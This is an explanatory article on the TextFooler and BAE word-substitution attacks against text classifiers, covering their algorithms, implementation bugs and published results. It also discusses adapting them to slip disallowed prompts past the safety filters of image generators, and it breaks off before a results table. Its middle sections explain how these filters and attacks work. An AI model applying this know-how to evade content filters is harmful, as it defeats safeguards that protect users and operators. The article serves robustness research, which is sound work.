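# Word-level adversarial text attacks (TextFooler and BAE) on text-to-image prompts, and why they fall short

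## Background: attacks on text classifiers, image generators and their filters

TextFooler (2019) and BAE (2020) are word-level attacks, which change a model's output by replacing or inserting whole words while trying to keep the meaning of the text. Both alter a few words to change the label assigned by a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories such as "positive review" and "negative review". TextFooler uses synonyms, while BAE uses words proposed by a masked language model, which is trained to predict a hidden word from the words around it.

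Researchers later applied these methods to image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, which draw a picture from a written prompt and have filters around them to block disallowed content. Since swapping a few words can change a classifier's decision, they used the same kind of swap to try to get a blocked prompt past a filter while the generator still drew what the original prompt described. The resulting pictures mostly no longer matched the original prompt, partly because of what counts as success for an attack on text and partly because of how a generator uses its prompt.

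### Adversarial examples in text

Adversarial attacks began in image recognition. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes early experiments in which tiny changes to a photograph's pixels often made a classifier give the wrong label, although people could still recognize the image easily. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

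Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced TextFooler, define the textual version by two conditions. Let F be the target model, meaning the model or filter whose decision the attack tries to change. Let X be the original text and X_adv the altered one. Then X_adv is an adversarial example if

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε.

The first condition requires the label to change. In the second, Sim scores the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. Either condition is trivial to meet without the other, because an attacker could change the label by replacing a positive review with a negative one, or preserve the meaning by leaving the review unchanged.

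Sim is a computed score that involves no human judgment. Beyond the formula, Jin and colleagues ask that people give the altered text the same label as the original, judge that it means the same, and find it natural and grammatical. A text can satisfy the formula without meeting any of these requirements. The paper uses "valid" for texts that satisfy the formula, but a stricter definition is more helpful, in which a valid adversarial example is an altered text that changes the model's output and still means the same as the original to a human reader.

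An attack can be designed to produce one particular wrong label or any wrong label. This distinction makes no difference for a safety filter, which has only two outputs, block and pass.

Text is much harder to perturb than an image. A pixel is a number, so an attacker can change it slightly, measure the change by subtraction, and compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the model's error fastest. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that words are discrete, so there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences and no way to compute a gradient with respect to a word. For example, no word lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". An attacker can convert words to numbers and change those numbers slightly, but the result will often not match any word in the language.

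A reader will also notice a strange word but not a slightly darker pixel, and a spelling or grammar checker may catch the word before the classifier runs. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) adds that altered text tends to read less naturally. Small edits to text can also greatly change its meaning. Zhang and Sheng's group give the example of deleting a negation, which reverses the sentiment of a sentence, whereas changing one pixel in a picture of a cat does not make it a picture of another animal.

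Attacks on text can change characters, words or whole sentences, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sorts changes to image prompts in the same way. Take the prompt "a brown horse in a field". A character-level change gives "a borwn horse in a field". A word-level change replaces, inserts or deletes a word, as in "a brown pony in a field". A sentence-level change rewrites the whole prompt, as in "Out on the grass stands a horse with a brown coat." Misspellings are the easiest to detect and repair. Rewriting allows the most freedom, but also leaves the most room for the meaning to change. Word substitution keeps every word correctly spelled and mostly preserves the syntax, but it can still change the meaning. Replacing "horse" with "pony" changes which animal is requested, which matters more when generating a picture than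 when classifying a review.

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes these attacks as search problems with four parts: a goal that defines success, a set of permitted changes, an order in which to try them, and constraints that the altered text must meet. In the definition above, the label change is the goal and the similarity threshold is a constraint.

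### Access to the target model

An attacker with white-box access knows the target model's architecture and parameters and can use them to compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Someone using an image generator over the internet normally has black-box access at best.

However, the term applies whether a classifier returns a confidence score, which is the probability it gives to a label, or only the label itself. Jin and colleagues assume that the target returns the score. Suppose a review's score for "positive" starts at 0.97, falls to 0.81 after one substitution and to 0.62 after the next. The attacker can tell that both substitutions helped and can keep them. If the classifier returned only the label, it would return "positive" all three times, and the attacker could not tell a useful substitution from a useless one.

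*Not Safe for All*, a fairness audit of image filters by Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), tested NSFW-T, an open-source text classifier that marks a prompt as toxic when its score exceeds 0.5. A prompt for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with an open laptop scored 0.07. The same request in African American Vernacular English scored 0.69. From the labels alone, "safe" and "toxic", a reader could not tell how far each score was from the threshold. The example also shows that a score can change substantially while the requested scene stays the same.

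### Measuring closeness of meaning

To compare meanings by arithmetic, the function Sim usually represents language as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A word vector represents one word. Training programs derive these vectors from large bodies of text, on the assumption that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, so the vectors for such words end up close together.

The assumption holds only roughly. Roth and colleagues note that near neighbours in such a space include "fast" and "slow", or "east" and "west", because opposites appear in similar sentences. They also point out that each word usually gets a single vector, however many senses it has, so "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine share a vector.

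The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors p and q with n numbers each,

cos(p, q) = (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖),

where ‖p‖ is the length of p, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take p = (3, 4) and q = (4, 3). The top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1 whatever their lengths, and vectors at right angles score 0.

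To compare whole sentences, Jin and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a Google model that turns an English text into 512 numbers. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes two versions. One uses a transformer, a type of neural network that represents each word in the context of all the others, and then adds the word representations together. The other needs less computation. It averages the vectors of single words and adjacent word pairs, then passes the average through a further network. The training text came from Wikipedia, web news, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums, supplemented by sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other.

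On a standard test of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, the transformer version's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.78 and the averaging version's at 0.72. These correlations are respectable, but the encoder could still place many pairs close together that a reader would not. For example, "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box" contain exactly the same words and the same pairs of adjacent words. An encoder that averages words and pairs would therefore assign them the same vector and a similarity of 1, although they describe different pictures.

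Cer and colleagues convert the cosine into an angular score, 1 − arccos(cosine)/π, because this worked better on average, while Jin and colleagues keep the plain cosine. A pair of sentences with a cosine of 0.96 scores about 0.91 on the angular scale, so the meaning of a threshold ε depends on which scale it uses. From here on, sentence similarity means the plain cosine between two sentence vectors.

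### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and gradually removing it, guided by the prompt. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) explains the steps in Stable Diffusion, using a prompt for "a cute and adorable bunny" as an example.

An image generator first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "a red cube" becomes "a", "red", "cu" and "be". A text encoder then turns the tokens into vectors that guide the image generation. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their descriptions from roughly 400 million pairs (*Generative Models*, 2026). Because of that training, CLIP's text vectors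 contain information about how the thing described tends to look. Newer generators use encoders from general language models. Stable Diffusion 3 combines CLIP with the language model T5, and FLUX.2 uses a large language model.

The picture starts as a grid of random numbers. A single number, the random seed, determines this starting noise, so one prompt gives different pictures under different seeds. To see how a change in wording affects the picture, researchers must therefore use the same seed for both prompts, as Kim and colleagues did for their pairs, or average over many seeds.

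A neural network called the denoiser then estimates how much of the grid is noise, and the program removes some of that noise. It repeats this step many times. To train the denoiser, the training program added known amounts of noise to real pictures, had the network predict the noise, and adjusted it to reduce the squared error. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion, made the process need much less computation by running it on a compressed version of the picture. If compression shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. A decoder expands the finished grid into the full image.

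The prompt enters at every one of these steps, through a mechanism called cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Each location in the unfinished picture supplies a query (a row of Q), and each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value (rows of K and V). The product QKᵀ measures how well each location matches each token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps these scores in a workable range, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. Each location then receives a mixture of the token values in those proportions. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) maps the weights word by word for a generator called Imagen, showing which regions of a picture go with "bear" and which with "bird".

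Stable Diffusion also amplifies the influence of the prompt. At each step the denoiser makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program moves from the second towards the first and well beyond it:

estimate used = empty + α × (prompted − empty), with α greater than 1.

At α = 7, one of the settings that Lee and colleagues let users try, whatever the prompt contributes to the estimate counts sevenfold.

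Spingarn and colleagues found evidence that the denoiser needs little from the prompt beyond its individual words and their positions. They replaced each token's vector with an average taken over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. This erased everything the encoder had computed about the relations between the words and kept only each word's meaning and position. Another AI model judged the resulting pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 and two FLUX models to be about as good, and as faithful to the prompt, as the normal ones. The generators could still distinguish prompts that used the same words in a different order. These systems are newer than the ones in the early attack experiments, so the finding may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that a picture depends heavily on the particular words in the prompt.

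### Safety filters

A safety filter is a check on the prompt, the picture or both that blocks disallowed content.

Text filters check the prompt before the generator runs. The simplest compare it with a list of forbidden terms. The list in the benchmark *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) ranges from 20 terms for some categories to 440 for logos. Other filters score the whole prompt with a classifier, as NSFW-T does, or measure how close the prompt's vector is to those of known harmful concepts.

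Image filters classify the finished image without using the prompt. Q16, one such filter, converts the image into a CLIP vector and uses cosine similarity to compare it with two learned vectors, one for risky content and one for harmless content. It then gives the image the label of the closer vector.

Filters on image generators can check both the prompt and the resulting image. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes a single monitoring model that checks all text and images going into the generator, then checks the final image before the user sees it. An attack that rewords the prompt therefore has to produce an image that also passes the final check.

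Developers can also build safeguards into the generator itself. Safe Latent Diffusion, one of the methods in the audit by Kim and colleagues, pushes the denoising steps away from harmful concepts. It changes the picture rather than blocking it, so it is not a filter in the sense above and returns no verdict that an attacker could try to flip.

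## How TextFooler replaces words with synonyms

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, first ranks the words of a text by how much each one contributes to the classifier's label. It then works down the ranking, replacing one word at a time with a near-synonym, until the label changes or the words run out. It uses the classifier's confidence scores both to rank the words and to choose the replacements.

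### Ranking the words

TextFooler estimates each word's importance by deleting it, sending the shortened text to the target model and recording how the confidence score changes. It uses this method because it doesn't have access to the model's gradients, which would show directly which words matter most.

Let Y be the label of the original text X, let F_Y(X) be the target's confidence in Y, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the shortened text keeps the label Y, the importance of w is the drop in confidence:

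I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

If the deletion changes the label to some other label Z, the formula adds the rise in confidence for Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)].

With only two labels, such as "block" and "pass", the extra term does not affect the ranking. The two scores add up to 1, so one rises by as much as the other drops, and the term doubles the importance of any word whose deletion flips the label. Those words would already rank above the rest, because only their deletion takes the original label's score below 0.5.

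The term matters when there are three or more labels. Suppose a classifier with four news topics gives an article 0.80 for "sports" and 0.10 for "business". Deleting one word lowers "sports" to 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over the other three topics. The label stays the same, so the word's importance is 0.40. Deleting a different word lowers "sports" only to 0.45 but raises "business" to 0.50. The label changes, so the importance is 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75, and TextFooler would try to replace this word first.

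Deleting words one at a time can understate the importance of words that have similar effects on the label. In "a charming, delightful film", deleting either adjective leaves the other, so both may get low scores even if the label depends on them together.

The ranking also takes one query per word before the attack tries any replacements. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, describe this kind of ranking as one of the most widely used in black-box text attacks. To save queries, they tested a version that first deletes whole sentences to find the most influential one, then looks for the important words inside it. Against DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, this reduced average queries on long film reviews from 425 to 362, while the success rate fell from 99% to 98%.

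The released TextFooler code replaces the word with a placeholder, whereas the formula deletes it. A user pointed this out on the code's GitHub page, and the person who replied had tried both methods and seen no obvious difference.

After ranking the words, TextFooler discards stop words (very common words such as "the" and "when") because replacing them tends to break the grammar. The stop-word list reproduced in TextAttack, a software library that reimplements published attacks, also contains "not", "never" and "without", so TextFooler cannot reverse a sentence's meaning by replacing its negation. It can still reverse the meaning by replacing an ordinary word with its opposite, which the choice of word vectors is meant to prevent.

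### Why ordinary word vectors confuse opposites

TextFooler finds synonyms by looking for nearby word vectors. This works badly with ordinary vectors because they place opposites close together. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where "hot" and "cold" appear in the same context.

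Newer models still have this problem. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, plotted the cosine similarities of synonym pairs and antonym pairs for several sets of word vectors, and the two distributions looked much alike. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, instead trained simple classifiers to recognise how two words were related from the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the model's layers, the classifiers recognised 91% of the antonym pairs and 72% of the synonym pairs. A trained classifier can therefore detect antonyms from a language model's internal vectors, but TextFooler uses plain cosine similarity, which separates antonyms badly from synonyms.

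### Counter-fitting

Jin and colleagues therefore used vectors from Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*. Counter-fitting takes a finished set of word vectors and moves them, guided by lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It defines the distance between two words as d = 1 − cosine and minimises the sum of three costs:

- for each antonym pair, max(0, 1 − d)
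- for each synonym pair, d
- for each pair of words that were close neighbours in the original vectors, max(0, d_new − d_old)

Suppose "hot" and "cold" start with a cosine similarity of 0.8, so that d = 0.2. Their antonym penalty is 0.8 and reaches zero only when the two vectors are at right angles. A synonym pair at the same distance has a penalty of 0.2, which reaches zero only when the vectors point in the same direction. The third penalty discourages separating words that were originally close, because the original vectors hold information about many words that the lists do not cover.

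Mrkšić and colleagues took 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from two existing databases and applied them to a vocabulary of 76,427 words. This procedure, called counter-fitting, took less than two minutes on a laptop. In one set of word vectors, the nearest neighbours of "east" included "west", "north" and "south" before counter-fitting, and were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly" afterwards.

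Counter-fitting also improved the vectors' results on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity of meaning. For the vectors that TextFooler later used, it raised the correlation with the human ranking from 0.69 to 0.74. This is higher than the average agreement between two annotators (0.67) but lower than the average agreement between one annotator and the combined ranking (0.78).

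Some errors remained after counter-fitting. The new neighbours of "British" included "London" and "BBC", which are related to the word but don't mean the same thing. Mrkšić and colleagues also listed 17 word pairs whose similarity was badly wrong in the original vectors. Counter-fitting repaired eight, five of which were not in the synonym or antonym lists, so the procedure does improve some pairs indirectly. But "bride" and "groom" remained too close, as did "dinner" and "breakfast". Swapping such words might not change the sentiment of a film review, but it would change the picture generated from a prompt.

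### Filtering the candidates

For each word in the ranking, TextFooler collects up to 50 of the nearest words whose cosine similarity to the original word is at least 0.7. Jin and colleagues chose these values by trial. A longer list or a lower threshold gives the attack more words to try, but the added words are further from the original in meaning.

The released code seems to have used a looser threshold than the paper describes. TextAttack's developers analysed the code, ran their own tests and reported a threshold of 0.5. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) also gives 0.5. The published results presumably came from the released code, and so from the looser threshold.

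TextFooler then keeps only the candidates with the same part of speech as the original word, so that an adjective replaces an adjective. In TextAttack's version, nouns and verbs may also replace each other.

TextFooler then puts each remaining candidate into the text, encodes the old and new versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and rejects the candidate if the two are not similar enough. The paper describes this similarity as a plain cosine, but TextAttack's developers found that the code uses an angular score and computes it incorrectly. The usual angular score is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two sentence vectors in radians. The code left out the division by π and computed 1 − θ, which made the check much stricter. With a threshold of 0.5, the correct formula would accept any angle up to 90 degrees, which would exclude almost nothing. The mistaken formula accepts angles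 only up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of at least 0.88.

TextAttack's sentence check also compares each new text with the previous version rather than the original, so several small changes can add up to a large one. It uses a window of 15 words and skips shorter texts, so a six-word prompt such as "A brown horse in a field" would get no check.

### Choosing a replacement and stopping

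TextFooler sends the target model one version of the text for each candidate that passed the filters. If any versions change the label, it picks the most similar to the original text of those that do, and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the original label and moves on to the next word in the ranking. If no candidate lowers the confidence, it leaves the word unchanged. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the ranking without changing the label.

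TextFooler uses a greedy search, which takes the best option at each step. It does not recalculate the word ranking after a replacement or reconsider a word it has already replaced. It can therefore miss a pair of substitutions that works together if neither lowers the score by itself.

### A worked example

Consider the review "a quiet but charming film with a slow plot". All the numbers here are invented. The classifier labels the review positive with a confidence of 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for "negative". TextFooler deletes each of the nine words in turn. The words "a" (twice) and "with" hardly affect the score, and the other six give these results:

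| Deleted word | Score for "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.35 | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 |
| but | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| quiet | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| plot | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| film | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Deleting "charming" flips the label, so the word's importance includes the rise in the "negative" score from 0.10 to 0.65. Deleting "slow" makes the review more positive, so its importance is below zero. TextFooler then removes the stop words "but", "a" and "with" from the ranking.

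TextFooler starts with "charming". Suppose the nearby words are "delightful", "lovely", "cute", "glamorous" and "charm". The part-of-speech check removes "charm", which is a noun or a verb. The sentence check requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.88, so it removes "glamorous", which has 0.84. (TextAttack's version would skip this check for such a short review.) The other three candidates give scores for "positive" of 0.88, 0.84 and 0.61. None of them flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "cute", which gives the lowest score.

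The text is now "a quiet but cute film with a slow plot", and the next word is "quiet". Three candidates survive the filters. "Calm" lowers the score to 0.57, "silent" to 0.44 and "hushed" to 0.41. "Silent" and "hushed" change the label to negative. TextFooler chooses "silent" because that version has a similarity of 0.93 to the original review, compared with 0.90 for "hushed", even though "hushed" lowers the score further.

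The result is "a silent but cute film with a slow plot". The attack used 16 queries: one for the original review, nine for the deletions and six for the candidates. The new text satisfies the formula for an adversarial example, and most people would probably still read it as mildly positive. But a silent film has no recorded sound, so the review now describes a different kind of film.

### Results on BERT

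Jin and colleagues attacked several classifiers, including a BERT model with 110 million parameters that they had trained further for each task. They used 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset. The MR dataset contains single sentences from film reviews, while IMDB contains full-length reviews. SNLI contains pairs of sentences derived from image captions, and the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. TextFooler changes only the second sentence.

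| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| AG's News (topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

On MR, the attack changed about three words in an average sentence and succeeded on roughly 87% of the sentences that BERT had classified correctly. On SNLI, it changed one or two words and succeeded on about 96%. On longer texts, it needed more queries but changed a smaller share of the words, probably because a long review has more words whose replacement could change the classification.

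In the fake-news task, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label a real article as fake and much harder to do the reverse. An attack on a safety filter is useful only if it changes the label from "block" to "pass", so a success rate averaged over both labels may be a poor measure of how often an attack would get through.

The reported average similarity between original and altered texts is 0.65 on MR and 0.45 on SNLI. These figures are hard to interpret, but if the missing division by π affected them too, they would correspond to cosines of about 0.94 and 0.85.

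TextFooler did better than the earlier attacks in the paper's comparison. Against a recurrent neural network on IMDB, it succeeded on 99.7% of texts and changed 5.1% of the words, while a genetic algorithm from 2018 succeeded on 97.0% and changed 14.7%. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and modifies the best ones. However, the two attacks had different rules for which substitutions to allow. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's rules and ran them against BERT on MR, the genetic search succeeded more often, at 95.0% against 91.1%. They concluded that TextFooler's higher success rate came from looser constraints, not a better search. The main advantage of TextFooler's search was that it needed an average of only 77 queries, while the genetic search needed more than 3,200.

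Texts altered to fool one classifier did not reliably fool others. When Jin and colleagues gave two older kinds of neural network the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, the networks still classified 84% and 85% of them correctly. Altered SNLI sentences fooled other models more often, reducing accuracy to 58% and 55%. An attacker who cannot query the target could prepare texts on a substitute model, but most altered long reviews would fail.

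### How much the ranking and the similarity check matter

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by choosing the words to replace at random, while keeping the replacement procedure and the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy on MR then fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. It fell to 80.8% instead of 12.5% on the news topics, and to 59.2% instead of 4.0% on SNLI.

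Most of the attack's strength evidently comes from knowing which words to change. The TextFooler paper calls the attack ineffective without the ranking, which seems too strong for SNLI, where changing randomly chosen words still lowered BERT's accuracy by 30 percentage points. In a sentence of eight words, a random choice will often hit an important one. The comparison also fixed the number of changed words but not the number of queries. An attacker who skipped the ranking would need one fewer query per word and could use those queries to try more replacements.

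Removing the sentence-similarity check made a smaller difference. BERT's accuracy on MR fell further, from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the average number of queries fell from 166 to 131, so the check blocks some replacements that would have fooled the classifier. In one review that called computer-animated faces "expressive", TextFooler chose "affective" with the check and "diction" without it. Neither is a good synonym, but "affective" is an adjective related to emotion.

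On SNLI, the sentence-similarity check had almost no effect: accuracy after the attack was 4.0% with it and 3.6% without it. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which they say is not very sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences. If their code skipped the check on short texts, as TextAttack's version does, a simpler explanation is that the check rarely ran.

### What human readers thought

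Jin and colleagues also asked people to judge 100 altered sentences from MR and 100 from SNLI. Two native English speakers completed each task. The SNLI sentences came from attacks on BERT, but the MR sentences came from attacks on a recurrent network, so the MR ratings do not apply to the texts that lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%.

The judges gave the altered sentence the same label as the original in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. In the remaining cases, the new words may have changed the correct label, so a classifier that changed its label was not necessarily wrong. Grammar ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.22 to 4.01 on MR and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI.

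The judges rated the meaning of each altered sentence as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The averages were 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. An average of 0.91 could mean that 9 sentences in 100 were dissimilar, or that 18 were ambiguous, with the rest similar. "Similar" is also a weak standard, since two similar sentences can still differ in an important detail. Judges in later studies, who were asked more directly whether the meaning had stayed the same, gave much less favourable answers.

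SNLI is the closest of these datasets to image prompts because its sentences are short and describe visible scenes. The attack worked best on SNLI, and the human ratings of label and meaning were lower there. The attack changed "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore", which would still suit roughly the same picture. In another sentence, it changed "band uniforms" to "band garment", which is ungrammatical and no longer mentions a uniform.

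### Later models

These results are from 2019, and language models have since become far larger and more capable, but small classifiers built on newer models have remained vulnerable. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, ran TextAttack's version of TextFooler on a classifier built from Qwen2.5, which cut its accuracy on film-review sentences from 93.47% to 5.66%. They tested only models with fewer than one billion parameters. Belde and colleagues used the same kind of word ranking, with synonyms from a dictionary database, against a classifier based on Llama 3. Their attack succeeded on 98% of IMDB reviews, with an average of 430 queries. In both studies the attacker could see the classifier's confidence scores.

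## How BAE replaces and inserts words with a masked language model

TextFooler uses the same list of candidates for a word wherever the word appears. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The restaurant service was poor". Because "poor" has a single vector for all its senses, a synonym list may include "broke", which suits a person without money but not bad service. A model that uses the rest of the sentence could produce "terrible". BAE (BERT-based Adversarial Examples) therefore gets its candidates from a masked language model. It keeps most of TextFooler's other steps but can also insert new words.

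### Masked language modelling

BAE uses the language model BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained on about 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words from books (*BERT*, 2018).

The training program picked 15% of the tokens at random for BERT to predict. It replaced 80% of these with a special marker that stands for a blank, replaced 10% with random tokens and left the last 10% as they were. Devlin and colleagues included the unmarked tokens because the marker never appears in the texts that BERT handles after training. For each picked position, BERT gives a probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 30,000, and training minimises

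loss = −Σ log p(original token | altered text),

where the sum runs over the picked positions.

Suppose the blank in "the food was ___" is "good" 30% of the time and "bad" 10% of the time in the training texts. BERT then minimises its average loss by giving "good" a probability of 0.30 and "bad" a probability of 0.10. It therefore learns which words tend to occur in a given place. The loss does not favour words that mean the same as the hidden one, and BERT can use only the surrounding text to predict what fills the blank.

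### The algorithm

BAE needs the target model's confidence scores. It ranks the words by deletion, as TextFooler does, and starts with the most important one.

It replaces that word with a blank and takes BERT's 50 most probable predictions. The attacker runs this copy of BERT, so the step uses no queries to the target. BAE then removes unsuitable predictions:

- stop words
- words with a different part of speech from the original, when it is replacing a word
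- antonyms of the original word, in sentiment tasks only, which it finds with the word vectors of Mrkšić and colleagues
- words that make the new sentence too different from the old one, with a threshold of 0.8 on the cosine similarity of their Universal Sentence Encoder vectors

BAE tries the remaining candidates on the target. It follows TextFooler's rules for choosing among them and for stopping.

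BAE adds each new blank to the already modified text, so one replacement can influence the next. For example, if BAE has already replaced "soup" with "room" in "the waiter was kind and the soup was hot", BERT fills the next blank in a sentence about a waiter and a room. TextFooler's synonym lists would stay the same after that replacement.

### Four ways to change the text

Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four versions of the attack. For the word "film" in "This film offers many delights and surprises", they work as follows:

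- BAE-R replaces the word, using the blank in "This ___ offers".
- BAE-I keeps the word and inserts another beside it, using "This ___ film offers" or "This film ___ offers".
- BAE-R/I does whichever of the two works better at that word.
- BAE-R+I first replaces the word and then inserts another next to the replacement.

The BERT classifier originally labelled this sentence positive. Each attack got it to return "negative" with these changes:

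| Attack | Changes |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | "film" became "flick", "offers" became "citations", "many" became "disparate", "delights" became "revel" |
| BAE-R | "film" became "movie", "many" became "enough" |
| BAE-I | added "lovely" before "film", "platform" after it, and "pleasant" before "delights" |
| BAE-R/I | added "lovely" before "film"; "offers" became "serves", "many" became "several", "delights" became "pleasure" |
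| BAE-R+I | "film" became "beautiful movie"; added "pleasant" before "delights" |

TextFooler's version, which begins "This flick citations disparate revel", is barely intelligible. TextFooler presumably replaced "offers" with "citations" because "offers" and "cites" are close in some sense, but the sentence needs a verb there and "citations" is a noun. The BAE-R sentence is grammatical and still favourable, although "enough delights" is fainter praise than "many delights". Insertion keeps all the original words but can still change the meaning, as when "film" becomes "film platform".

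### Fitting the context and keeping the meaning

Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT's candidates can fit a sentence but change its meaning. If BAE masks "good" in "the food was good", BERT may predict "bad", which fits the grammar and context but reverses the review. The same limitation applies to their first example, "The restaurant service was poor". With "poor" masked, the context can rule out "broke" but doesn't favor "terrible" over "excellent", so only BAE's filters can reject "excellent".

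BAE's sentence-similarity filter is much weaker than its threshold of 0.8 suggests, at least for short texts. BAE is built on TextFooler's code and keeps its 15-word window. In emails that TextAttack's developers reproduce, Garg and Ramakrishnan explain that the threshold falls to 0.1 for texts shorter than this window, so the filter accepts almost any new text. The filter also compares each version with the one just before it, not with the original.

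Four of the seven datasets in the BAE experiments have an average length below 15 words, so the similarity filter did very little for most texts in those datasets. The results are consistent with this. On Amazon reviews, which average 10 words, the texts that BAE-R altered had an average similarity to the originals of only 0.77, which would be impossible if every altered text had to score at least 0.8.

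For longer texts the check was stricter than the paper describes, because BAE inherited TextFooler's failure to divide the angle by π. A score of 1 − θ ≥ 0.8 allows an angle of at most 0.2 radians, or a cosine of at least 0.98. TextAttack's developers tried to correct for this with a threshold of 1 − 0.2/π ≈ 0.936. That threshold is meant for angular similarity, but their code applies it to the plain cosine, which allows angles up to about 21 degrees instead of 11. TextAttack's threshold is therefore looser than the original BAE's, although TextAttack does compare each version with the original text.

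TextAttack's version also leaves out the antonym filter, so it would allow a change from "the food was good" to "the food was bad". The swap passes the part-of-speech check because both words are adjectives, and TextAttack's code skips the similarity check because the sentence has only four words. If the classifier then labels the new sentence as negative, the attack counts as a success, even though the label is correct.

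Antonyms are a small part of the problem. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took words that TextFooler had replaced in news texts and collected BERT's 30 most probable fillers for each. They sorted these with WordNet, a database of word senses. On average, only 0.08 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, or about one for every 12 words replaced. Another 0.36 were synonyms in some other sense, 0.06 were antonyms, and almost 29 were neither related to the original in any of these ways nor another form of it. The 30 words with the nearest counter-fitted vectors included no antonyms and more synonyms in the right sense, but still only 0.22 on average.

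WordNet is a strict standard, since a usable replacement doesn't have to be a listed synonym, but the examples suggest that strictness isn't the main explanation. In a headline about a private team's rocket launch, BERT proposed replacing "team" with sensible words such as "company" and "group", but also with "helicopter", "charity" and "planet".

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) write in *BERT is Robust!* that "fitting into the context and preserving semantics is not the same thing". They ran TextAttack's BAE against BERT classifiers on longer texts, where the similarity check does run, and it succeeded on 14.27% of news texts and 31.50% of Yelp reviews. When they also required each new word to have a counter-fitted cosine of at least 0.5 with the old one, the same threshold as in TextFooler's released code, BAE's success rates fell to 0.32% and 0.41%. Almost none of its earlier successes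 would have met this fairly loose standard of word similarity.

### Results

Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked BERT classifiers on seven datasets. Amazon, Yelp, IMDB and MR contain sentences from reviews. MPQA contains short expressions of opinion, Subj contains sentences to label as subjective or objective, and TREC contains questions to sort by type. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

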